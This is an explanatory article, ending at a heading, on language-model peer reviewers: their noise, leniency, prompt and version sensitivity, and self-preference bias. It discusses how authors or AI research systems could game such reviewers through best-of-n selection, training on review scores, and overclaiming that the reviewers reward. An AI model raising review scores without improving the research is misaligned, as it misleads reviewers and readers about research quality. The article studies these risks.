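# Can Automated Research Reviewers Be Gamed, and Do They Pull Research Toward Their Own Preferences?

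## What is an automated reviewer, and what would it mean to game it or for it to drift?

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a piece of research and returns a written assessment, a score or both. It does part of the work of peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Most of the evidence on automated reviewing comes from machine learning, a field that publishes mainly through large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI. At these conferences, authors submit a paper without their names on it, and three or four reviewers each write comments and give a rating. The authors reply, then a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

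The number of papers has grown faster than organisers can comfortably recruit reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as for 2025. Their automated system reviewed 22,977 of those papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. At that price, an author or an AI system that writes papers can test version after version on an automated reviewer until the score goes up, whether or not the research has improved.

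### From paper to score

The simplest automated reviewer takes a paper, instructions and a scoring form, and produces a written review and a score. The instructions often follow those that a conference gives its human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) gave three models the role of an ICLR 2026 reviewer, questions to work through (what problem the paper tackles, whether it supports its claims) and a rating scale. Scoring forms differ between venues and years. The NeurIPS 2021 form used a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold, while the ICLR 2027 form has only four ratings, from clear rejection to clear acceptance.

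Larger systems split reviewing into stages. The AAAI system made five passes over each paper, on its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, with a code interpreter for checking mathematics and a web search for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners, produces whole machine learning papers and has its own reviewer. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented the first version, which already used the NeurIPS guidelines. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the current one, in which a model writes five independent reviews and a further call, acting as area chair, merges them into a verdict.

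An automated reviewer's ratings depend heavily on which model it uses. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave successive versions of commercial models the same ICLR 2027 submissions and instructions. The share of papers with an accept-side rating fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and by 53 between two versions of Google's Gemini. When the same version was run twice, at most five of about two dozen papers switched between accept-side and reject-side ratings. Guo calls the change in ratings between model versions version drift. A result about an automated reviewer therefore applies to one model version with one set of instructions, and it may not hold for the provider's next release.

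### What people use the score for

The mildest use of an automated reviewer is to advise human reviewers. At AAAI, every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation. In a later survey, 13.8% of the committee members who answered agreed that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. An author who pleases such a reviewer gains little unless its praise influences a human.

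A score can also count toward the decision. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some venues are experimenting with fully automated reviewers and that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review. A model's score also counts unofficially when a human reviewer submits the model's review and rating as their own. A classifier labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a proposal by two Harvard researchers, Gary King and Steven Worthington, for some journals to drop routine human reviews and have an editor judge the paper, an AI review and the author's reply.

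An AI research system can use scores to decide what to do next. The AI Scientist runs its experiments as a branching search, and at the end of each stage a language model assesses the candidates and picks the one the next stage starts from. That model judges experiments rather than finished papers, but a system can select papers in the same way, by writing several drafts and keeping the one with the highest review score. This is called best-of-n selection. The score can also serve as a training reward, which the model is trained to increase. Developers use scores too, though at a slower pace, when they compare whole systems with an automated reviewer, as *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) did, and then build on the best one. A human author submits a paper only a few times a year, but a search or training run can query the reviewer as often as its budget allows, and no one has to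 read the drafts in between.

### The parts of a score

A review score can be written as a sum:

S = V + B + e

S is the score on the review form, and the only term that is visible. V is research quality, meaning the soundness, novelty and importance that the score is meant to measure. B is reviewer preference, the stable part of the score that depends on anything other than quality, such as prose style or the familiarity of the topic. The last term, e, is review noise, the part of the score that changes when the same paper is reviewed again. The sum is a simplification, since a polished style might help a weak paper more than a strong one, but it separates two problems that need different remedies.

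Averaging repeated reviews reduces noise but does not remove a reviewer's preferences. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model rated about 230 abstracts five times each. Single runs agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.417 on a measure that reaches 1 for identical scores. Averaging all five did not improve agreement with the papers' true accept-or-reject outcomes at a fixed cut-off of 6. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 however many runs were averaged, because averaging did not change the general level of the scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of writing style in 504 ICLR submissions, had each model review ten papers ten times, so that any change in score after a rewrite can be compared with the variation between repeated reviews.

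Among human reviewers, one person's dislike of theory papers works like noise, because each new committee has different tastes. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a statistical analysis of nine years of ICLR reviews, accordingly counts the strictness of individual reviewers as noise. If one model reviews every paper, its taste belongs to B instead, because every author faces the same taste each time.

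Suppose two papers, P and Q, have equal research quality, with V = 5.5 for both on a ten-point scale. The reviewer's bias adds 0.5 to P's score for its familiar framing (B = +0.5) and subtracts 0.5 from Q's for its unusual framing (B = −0.5), and noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance. P then scores 5 or 7 and Q scores 4 or 6, so P scores higher three times in four although neither paper is better. Averaging many reviews removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the scores become 6 and 5 and P wins every time.

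Suppose Q's author rewrites the introduction in the manner of P. Q's preference term rises from −0.5 to +0.5 and its expected score from 5 to 6, while V stays at 5.5. This is gaming because B rises and V does not. Baumann and colleagues apply much the same test, looking for higher scores without a genuine improvement in scientific content. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, use the word more narrowly, to mean optimising a submission solely to suit automated reviews. Leaving intent out of the definition is useful in practice because a training process can raise B without having a motive.

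V as defined here leaves out clarity, a choice that not everyone would make. Even a rewrite that helps readers therefore counts as gaming if it raises the score and nothing else has changed. But the NeurIPS form asked reviewers to comment on clarity alongside originality, quality and significance, so a reviewer who rates a clearer paper higher is following the instructions. Someone who includes clarity in V will find less gaming in the same data.

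Suppose other authors notice what worked for Q and copy it the following year. The average B rises, and the unusual framings disappear. Drift is a rise in the average B, or a loss of variety in B, over repeated rounds. It can happen without bad faith, and each individual rewrite may be harmless.

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because an imperfect score can still be worth optimising up to a point.

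### Three loops

The shortest loop revises a single paper. Hatzel and colleagues built one where a model reviews a draft, another call to the model edits the draft in response, and the new draft goes back for review. This repeats ten times. The loop changes the text but not the reviewer or the editor, and any gaming stays within that paper. The AI Scientist's search over experiments is also this kind of loop, because it discards candidates without changing the underlying models.

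Each round of training on review scores adjusts the writing model's weights toward whatever raised the score. Habits the model picks up this way can reappear in papers on other topics and in papers read by people who never used that reviewer.

A research field adapts to its reviewers more slowly, and without anyone directing the process. People see what gets accepted and choose topics, methods and phrasing accordingly. The reviewer may also change over those years as providers replace their models. King and Worthington warn specifically about this feedback loop, in which AI reviews could push both individual papers and science as a whole toward the same arguments and conclusions.

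Evidence from one loop is of limited use for judging the others. Ten rounds of editing can show that a score changes, but not that a model in training would find the same weakness, or that thousands of researchers, who also answer to readers, funders and rivals, would shift in the same direction.

### Why research quality is hard to observe

Gaming and drift both depend on V, which nobody can observe directly. The obvious substitute is a human committee's decision, and the organisers of NeurIPS have tested how stable those decisions are. In 2021 the programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees did not know about the duplication.

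Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the two committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If both had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. The process is much more consistent than random selection, but a second run would still replace about half of the accepted papers. An earlier, smaller version of the experiment in 2014 had similar results.

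Some of this disagreement is mild. When the chairs counted borderline recommendations as consistent, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. In a follow-up survey, area chairs and senior area chairs judged in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, in 45% that their own committee was right, and in 7% that the other committee was. The design let some authors put more effort into replying to the kinder set of reviews, which may have skewed the results. In a companion survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed about a third of the time, which raises the possibility that V is not a single number.

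Agreement between committees doesn't prove quality either. If most reviewers prefer a certain kind of paper, both committees will accept it, and the shared preference will look like quality. Huang attributes 38% to 58% of the variance in ICLR scores, depending on the year, to paper quality. That share would include any taste the reviewers have in common. It also includes agreement reached through discussion, since the public scores are the final ones.

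### Comparing like with like

A fair test of an automated reviewer has to include this human baseline, and that baseline depends heavily on which scores are compared. In the initial reviews for ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.264 between human reviews of the same paper at ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-technology conferences. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.586, which is higher largely because averages contain less noise. A study that compares five pooled model reviews with one human reviewer therefore favours the model.

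Guo's own comparison is more even-handed. For each paper, it used the average of two human reviewers' scores as the reference and compared a third human's score and a model's score with it. Three models reached correlations of 0.31 to 0.44, against 0.14 to 0.23 for the third human on the same papers, although the uncertainty intervals for the differences just include zero. Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted final decisions at ICLR 2026 better than automated scores did, at 0.822 against 0.710 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, area chairs could see those human scores when they made their decisions, which gives the humans an advantage unrelated to judging quality.

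Reviewers with similar overall accuracy can make opposite kinds of error. Yamada and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's reviewer matched ICLR decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for one NeurIPS committee matched to the other, though they note that the two figures come from different pools of papers. A conference that relied on the automated reviewer would have a very different programme, because it accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with a human figure of 17%, and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted, compared with a human figure of 52%.

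*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) points out that a matching average, a matching score for each paper and a matching order are separate claims. For example, the rankings from Guo's two Claude versions correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers, but the two versions' acceptance shares differed by 44 points. The quality of the written comments is also a separate question. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts. Three former journal editors, given ten pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. This is evidence about how useful the text is, though it comes from a small sample in a paper not yet peer reviewed, and it does not show whether a score from the same model would track V.

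Part of the problem can be handled without human verdicts. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) inserts logical contradictions into conference papers and checks whether a review system finds them, so the right answer is known before the review begins. This tests one component of soundness, but there is no comparable known answer for novelty or importance.

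## What do language-model reviewers reward when nobody is trying to influence them?

Novelty and importance can't be checked against a correct answer, so most studies compare a model's scores with the scores human reviewers gave the same papers. Baumann and colleagues made this comparison for 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, using reviewer agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude. Each agent reads a paper as a PDF and returns a full review with a rating. The agents' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores, but 0.49 with each other. The agents also gave much higher scores, with GPT averaging 7.3 and Claude 6.1 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

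The high averages show that the models use the scale differently from people. The low correlation is weaker evidence for the usual interpretation that the models are poor judges and share the same errors, because human reviewers agree with one another about as little.

### How much agreement to expect

Hatzel and colleagues cite Baumann's own figures for the correlation between human reviewers of the same paper, which are 0.137 in a subsample and 0.180 across all ICLR reviews. They report 0.264 for ACL Rolling Review. An AI-human correlation of 0.15 therefore falls within the human range.

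*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives a more intuitive version of the same baseline. It used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to measure how often two sets of reviewers ranked a pair of papers in the same order. Excluding ties, they agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for two individual reviewers is probably somewhat higher, because the people in each set changed from paper to paper.

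Noise in the human scores also limits how closely any reviewer can match them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* estimated the reliability of ICLR 2025 scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects differences between papers on which reviewers agree. It was 0.327 for a single reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. Even a perfect judge of this consensus could reach a correlation no higher than the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.81 against the average of four reviewers and 0.57 against a single reviewer. This limit also depends on which papers a study includes, so correlations from differently chosen sets of papers are not comparable. In a test set chosen to cover the whole range of scores, the limit rose to 0.951, since very good and very bad papers are easier to tell apart.

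The two models might agree more than people do because their scores contain less noise or because they share a preference. If they agreed only because both tracked what human reviewers also track, their correlation with a single human should be about √(0.137 × 0.49), or 0.26. The observed correlation is only 0.15, which suggests that the models share something that the human reviewers lack. This could be a taste or an aspect of quality that people miss. But 60 papers are too few to settle it. If the papers are treated as independent observations, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.15 is roughly −0.11 to 0.39, which includes 0.26.

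Baumann and colleagues think a shared bias is the more likely explanation for the correlations. They therefore argue against replacing human reviewers, because combining several reviews partly cancels the biases of individual reviewers but not a bias that the models share. The argument is sound if the bias exists, but the correlations alone can't establish that it does.

### Other yardsticks

Human scores did better than AI scores on a different test, separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Baumann and colleagues compared them on 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

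Area chairs see the scores before they decide, so their decisions partly depend on the scores. Huang's statistical model of how ICLR turns reviews into decisions reaches an AUC of 0.933. This circularity affects both of Baumann's figures, because the AI-generated reviews were also official reviews, which people had submitted as their own. Area chairs who recognised them may have given them less weight. The human average also probably rested on more reviews per paper, since only about a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, and averaging more reviews reduces noise. People who submitted AI-generated reviews may also have chosen the ratings themselves. The gap of 0.11 is some evidence about AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026, but it is a poor estimate of how well a model judges papers.

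Later citations avoid the circularity, although fame and fashion influence them too. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes a model trained to predict acceptance. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the model's estimated chance of acceptance tracked later citations about as well as the human review scores did, with a correlation of about 0.25. A model trained on past decisions may behave quite differently from a general-purpose model with a review prompt. Citations are also a weak measure of human reviewers' judgment. Baumann and colleagues cite a retrospective study of NeurIPS 2014 that found no correlation between review scores and citation impact among accepted papers.

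### Right order, wrong level

Correlation doesn't measure how generous a reviewer is. A model that scores every paper one point too high still correlates perfectly with the human scores. Hatzel and colleagues therefore measured both correlation and average error on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, where the overall score runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They tried six models with five review prompts each. Their baseline was to guess 2.5 for every paper, which gives an average error of 0.68.

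| Reviewer | Average error, all five prompts | Average error, best prompt | Correlation, all five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.281 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.180 |
| Constant guess of 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |

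Averaged over the prompts, every model did worse than the constant guess. With each model's best prompt, meaning the one with the highest correlation, only GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini beat the constant guess, and only very slightly. For three of the models, the best prompt had a larger error than the average prompt, so a prompt that improved the ranking of the papers could make the scores themselves less accurate.

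The constant guess is hard to beat because most human scores lie near the middle of the scale, but it is useless because it gives every paper the same score. Human reviewers had an average error of 0.25. This is an unreliable benchmark because the rejected papers averaged just over 1.1 reviews each, and only 26 of them had more than one.

Hatzel and colleagues conclude that the models' correlations are comparable with human agreement, and that Qwen3.6-35B slightly exceeds it, at 0.281 against 0.264. The comparison favours the models because each model's score was compared with the closest score from a human reviewer of the same paper, while the human figure comes from ordinary comparisons between reviewers. Pooling accepted and rejected papers also favours the models. Human reviewers agreed much more about rejected papers (0.408) than accepted ones (0.210), but the models did not. Qwen's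 correlations were 0.169 for rejected papers and 0.208 for accepted ones.

### Generous and strict models

Leniency depends on the model, so Baumann's averages don't mean that all automated reviewers are lenient. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, gave 12 models the same review form and 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models gave higher scores than the human reviewers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was among the most generous, scoring papers 1.50 to 2.43 points above the human reviewers on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below the human reviewers at both ICLR conferences, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored below them at all three conferences. Strict models could also be overconfident, and most of the 12 reported more confidence in their reviews than the human reviewers did, typically by 0.3 to 0.8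 points.

Newer models differ just as much. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) ran six automated reviewers on 150 ICLR 2026 papers. Three of Google's Gemini models and a reviewer called Jev rated 80% to 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, did so for 7% to 17%. The conference accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions. The rank correlation between any two reviewers' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some pairs of models agreed no better than two people do. The shared taste that Baumann and colleagues describe may be limited to certain pairs of models.

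Leniency of this kind is the easiest fault to correct. A conference that accepts the top quarter of its papers would accept the same ones if one model added two points to every score. The added points matter when the outcome depends on a fixed cutoff, or when a lenient model reviews some papers and a strict model reviews others.

An offset that varies with the paper is more serious. Li and colleagues report that models overrate weaker submissions in particular. Part of this is a statistical effect that would appear with any second reviewer, human or not, because a paper with very low scores has often had bad luck as well as real faults. On ICLR 2025 papers, the offset was also often larger in machine learning systems and causal reasoning than in neuroscience or reinforcement learning. A reviewer with such an offset favours some fields over others even if it ranks the papers within each field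 perfectly.

### Features that move a score

To show that a feature affects the score independently of quality, an experiment has to change that feature without changing the research. This is simple for author prestige. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) used two prompts that were byte-for-byte identical except that one contained a line naming the author. Any consistent difference between the two ratings must come from that line.

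Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, similarly gave two advanced models controlled versions of ICLR 2025 submissions and found that the models favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones. Conferences that hide authors' names should avoid most of this bias, but a research system that scores published papers or public drafts with the names still on them lacks that protection.

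Removing the authors' names from a paper may not hide their prestige from a model that saw the paper during training. A model can also appear to predict an acceptance decision that it remembers from training. Guo checked for such memory by giving models only a paper's title, with no web access, and asking whether they recognised it. The models also had to guess the first author and say whether a conference had accepted the paper. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test papers may have been in the models' training data.

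Wang and colleagues also isolated the effect of assertive wording by varying how strongly a paper stated its claims. The models penalised cautious writing. Caution is often accurate, so this penalty rewards authors who claim more than their evidence supports. The same models also gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence.

The effect may depend on how the caution is expressed. In Baumann's experiment, the rewritten papers scored higher on average and contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", as well as more emphatic ones, such as "robust". The rewrites changed many things at once, so we can't conclude from them that hedging is harmless. But both results don't fit a simple rule that automated reviewers give lower scores for every hedge.

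Length is harder to assess, because longer papers often contain more work. In Hatzel's data, accepted papers cluster around 7,500 words, near the page limit, while rejected papers are spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000. A reviewer that preferred longer papers would therefore agree with the conference's decisions more often than chance, and its bias would look like good judgment. Wang and colleagues list a bias toward verbosity among the known weaknesses of automated reviewers, which mistake dense jargon and complicated mathematics for rigour. Measuring the length bias would require versions of one paper that differ only in length.

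Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which found models 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. An author who is open about a paper's faults thus gives the model criticisms to repeat, and one who hides them may get a milder review. This evidence comes from the text of reviews rather than from scores, so it does not show whether disclosing limitations lowers a paper's score.

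Models and human reviewers also criticize different things. Li and colleagues sorted the weaknesses listed in each review by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did. The gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, by up to 13 points. An author who revises to satisfy one of these models will get little feedback on confusing prose and a lot on missing experimental details.

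### The effect of the prompt

The instructions given to the model matter as much as many features of the paper. Hatzel tested five prompts, from a bare request for a review to one with the conference's guidelines and the persona of a senior expert. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an average error of 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five. No prompt was best for every model, and no model had the same best prompt for accepted and rejected papers. More detailed instructions did not reliably help, and the models were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict.

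A prompt can also improve one aspect of a model's scores without improving another. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, a study of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, tried ten prompt conditions on DeepSeek-V3.2. The changes had different effects on the average score, the match with human scores on individual papers, and the ranking of papers. An organiser who adjusts a prompt until the model's average score equals the human average therefore still doesn't know whether the model ranks papers well.

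The prompt partly determines the reviewer's preference, B, so a small change in the prompt's wording can change B for every paper at once.

### Does the same paper get the same score?

An October 2026 study from the University of Auckland, led by Zongrui Yang, tested how consistently language models score the same paper. According to a news account, *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), the researchers collected nearly 14,000 automated reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

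Ten identical scores in a row is a very strict test, so Voss goes too far in concluding that automated review lacks the most basic requirement of a reliable system. If each run had a 94.5% chance of returning a paper's usual score, all ten would match for only about 57% of papers. Voss also reports that, depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs. Those scores vary little compared with the disagreement between two human reviewers.

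Other measurements also show modest noise for some models and large noise for others. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the average difference between two reviews of the same paper ranged from 0.12 to 0.81 points, depending on the language model. When asked for a rating alone, Claude Sonnet changed its rating in only 6% of cases. *Style over Substance?* found that repeated scores from four of its six models had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24, enough to move many papers across an acceptance threshold. *PaperScorer* found GPT-5.4 almost deterministic and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticeably variable.

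Averages over many papers can hide this noise. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four models three times with the same prompt, each model's average error hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Yet at least one of the three scores differed for 40.5% of the papers, and the scores were more than half a point apart for 22.1%. These differences cancel out across nearly a thousand papers, but they still affect the score an individual paper receives.

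Splitting a judgment into many small checks can make it less stable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, grades each submission against a list of criteria and passes it only if it meets every relevant one. If a second run rates a single criterion differently, the overall verdict can reverse.

Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer that always gives a score of 2.5 is perfectly repeatable. Noise in the scores can even offer some protection against gaming, because an author who tests small changes cannot easily tell which ones helped. Consistent scores make a reviewer's fixed preferences easier to find.

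### Where models do well

Automated reviewers get their best results on written comments, especially those about technical errors. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary of the AAAI survey, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. These are opinions about usefulness, and a confident but mistaken criticism can look useful until someone checks it. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for current error-detection tools.

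Results from outside machine learning are mixed. In a preliminary comparison for BMJ journals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, automated reviews scored higher than human ones for constructiveness, at 4.00 against 3.00. King and Worthington cite two other studies with opposite results. In one, which covered 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, at a cardiology journal, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which was which, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

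The choice of judge may affect such comparisons. King and Worthington's study covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Times Higher Education reports that the study's AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair, while former editors preferred it in 87% of pairs. The editors' judgment is more persuasive, because a model may favour text that resembles its own.

Hatzel and colleagues used a model to check how many of the weaknesses named by human reviewers also appeared in the automated review. GPT-5.4 did best, naming 48% of them for accepted papers and 54% for rejected ones. They did not check the matching model's judgments against human ones. Human reviewers may also be wrong about a weakness that the automated review leaves out, so matching about half is not necessarily a poor result.

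Planting errors, as Clanuwat did, gives a firmer answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 9 or 12 errors into each of 15 real papers and gave the papers to a range of review systems. Six systems it compared in detail had similar overall detection rates but caught noticeably different errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. Two of them agreed barely more often than chance on errors in citations and numbers. A second system can therefore catch errors that the first one misses, even if neither is better overall. Finding one planted error did not make a system much more likely to find another in the same paper, so an automated review that correctly identifies a serious mistake may still have missed others.

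## Do language-model reviewers favour work written by language models?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output, or output like it, above equally good work from elsewhere. It could distort reviewing at conferences, where authors and reviewers often use the same commercial models, and in AI research systems, where one model can both write a paper and score it.

The term can mean that a model favours only text it wrote itself, text from its whole model family (such as other versions of GPT or Claude), or AI-written text from any company's model. Switching to a reviewer from another company would remove a preference for text from the same family, but not a preference for AI-written text in general.

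### Separating preference from quality

Suppose a GPT reviewer gives GPT-written papers an average score of 7 and human-written papers an average of 6. This gap alone doesn't show that the reviewer favours GPT-written work, because the GPT-written papers may be better. In the sum S = V + B + e, a difference in research quality (V) and a difference in reviewer preference (B) have the same effect on the score (S).

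One remedy is to add a second reviewer. If Claude gives the same two groups of papers 6.6 and 6, its gap is 0.6 points, so the GPT reviewer's gap is 0.4 points larger. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the quality of the papers and the general strictness of each reviewer, but it also cancels any preference the two reviewers share. If both models add half a point to AI-written text, the result is still 0.4. Comparisons between models can therefore reveal a preference for a model's own text or its family's text, but detecting a preference for AI-written text in general requires a comparison with human readers or a known right answer.

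To isolate family preference, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) crosses judges with writing models from different families and never has a judge score its own output.

A judge's raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers its own answers, can also overstate or hide its bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, with estimates ranging from +0.32 to +2.94. Claude Opus placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first, and it inflated its own scores by only 0.02. Two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred their own answers in only 30.2% and 18.8% of comparisons, yet they still ranked those answers higher than the outside judges did.

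### The original finding and later controls

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from people, and self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts. "Self" here only means that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, and the paper does not claim that a model has any notion of itself. In experiments on news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

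Later studies examined how much of this preference was due to the quality of the models' own text. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that stronger models show more self-preference, but that much of it reflects better output.

A judge can also choose its own bad answer by mistake. A model that cannot solve a maths problem will probably also struggle to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it. They then replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

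Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. The results for news summaries reversed. On one dataset, GPT-4 had a 49.2% chance of choosing its own inferior summary, but it was 17.8 percentage points more likely to choose another model's inferior summary. That comparison used only 59 examples, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours GPT text, the GPT-4 summaries it rated inferior would be unusually weak, which would make GPT-4's self-preference look smaller than it is.

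Models also differ widely around this average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of this remained after the control. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably help. Because the replacement answers also come from language models, the control would not detect a preference for AI-written text in general, which may matter more when people and models compete for the same places at a conference.

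Self-preference seems to matter less when a judge has a clear answer to check against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models from different companies judged whether each automated review had found the errors planted in a paper. For reviews from eight systems, each built on a single model family, the researchers compared the judge from the same family with the other two. The same-family judge gave the reviews a detection rate that was 1.37 percentage points lower on astrophysics papers and about the same on machine learning papers. This task is close to looking up an answer, so the result may not carry over to judgments of novelty or importance.

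### Do models favour predictable text?

A model might favour its own text because it finds that text predictable, without recognising who wrote it. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words it reads. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, since it wrote the text by choosing likely tokens.

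*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared the models' verdicts with human ones. The models favoured responses with lower perplexity, meaning text more predictable to the model, more strongly than people did, whether or not one of the responses was the judge's own. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of a preference for familiar text, so judges could also favour similar writing by other models or by people.

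Two later studies suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. Its measure of self-preference, which exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own work, was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. This fits the recognition account, but a judge that tends to label good answers as its own would produce the same pattern.

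*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages and found only a modest correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones. This is a language bias rather than self-preference, but it shows that perplexity does not fully explain a judge's preferences.

All of these studies used material much shorter than a research paper. If the preference for predictable text extends to papers, language-model reviewers could mark down novel work, since an unfamiliar idea is often harder to predict.

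### AI-assisted papers at conferences

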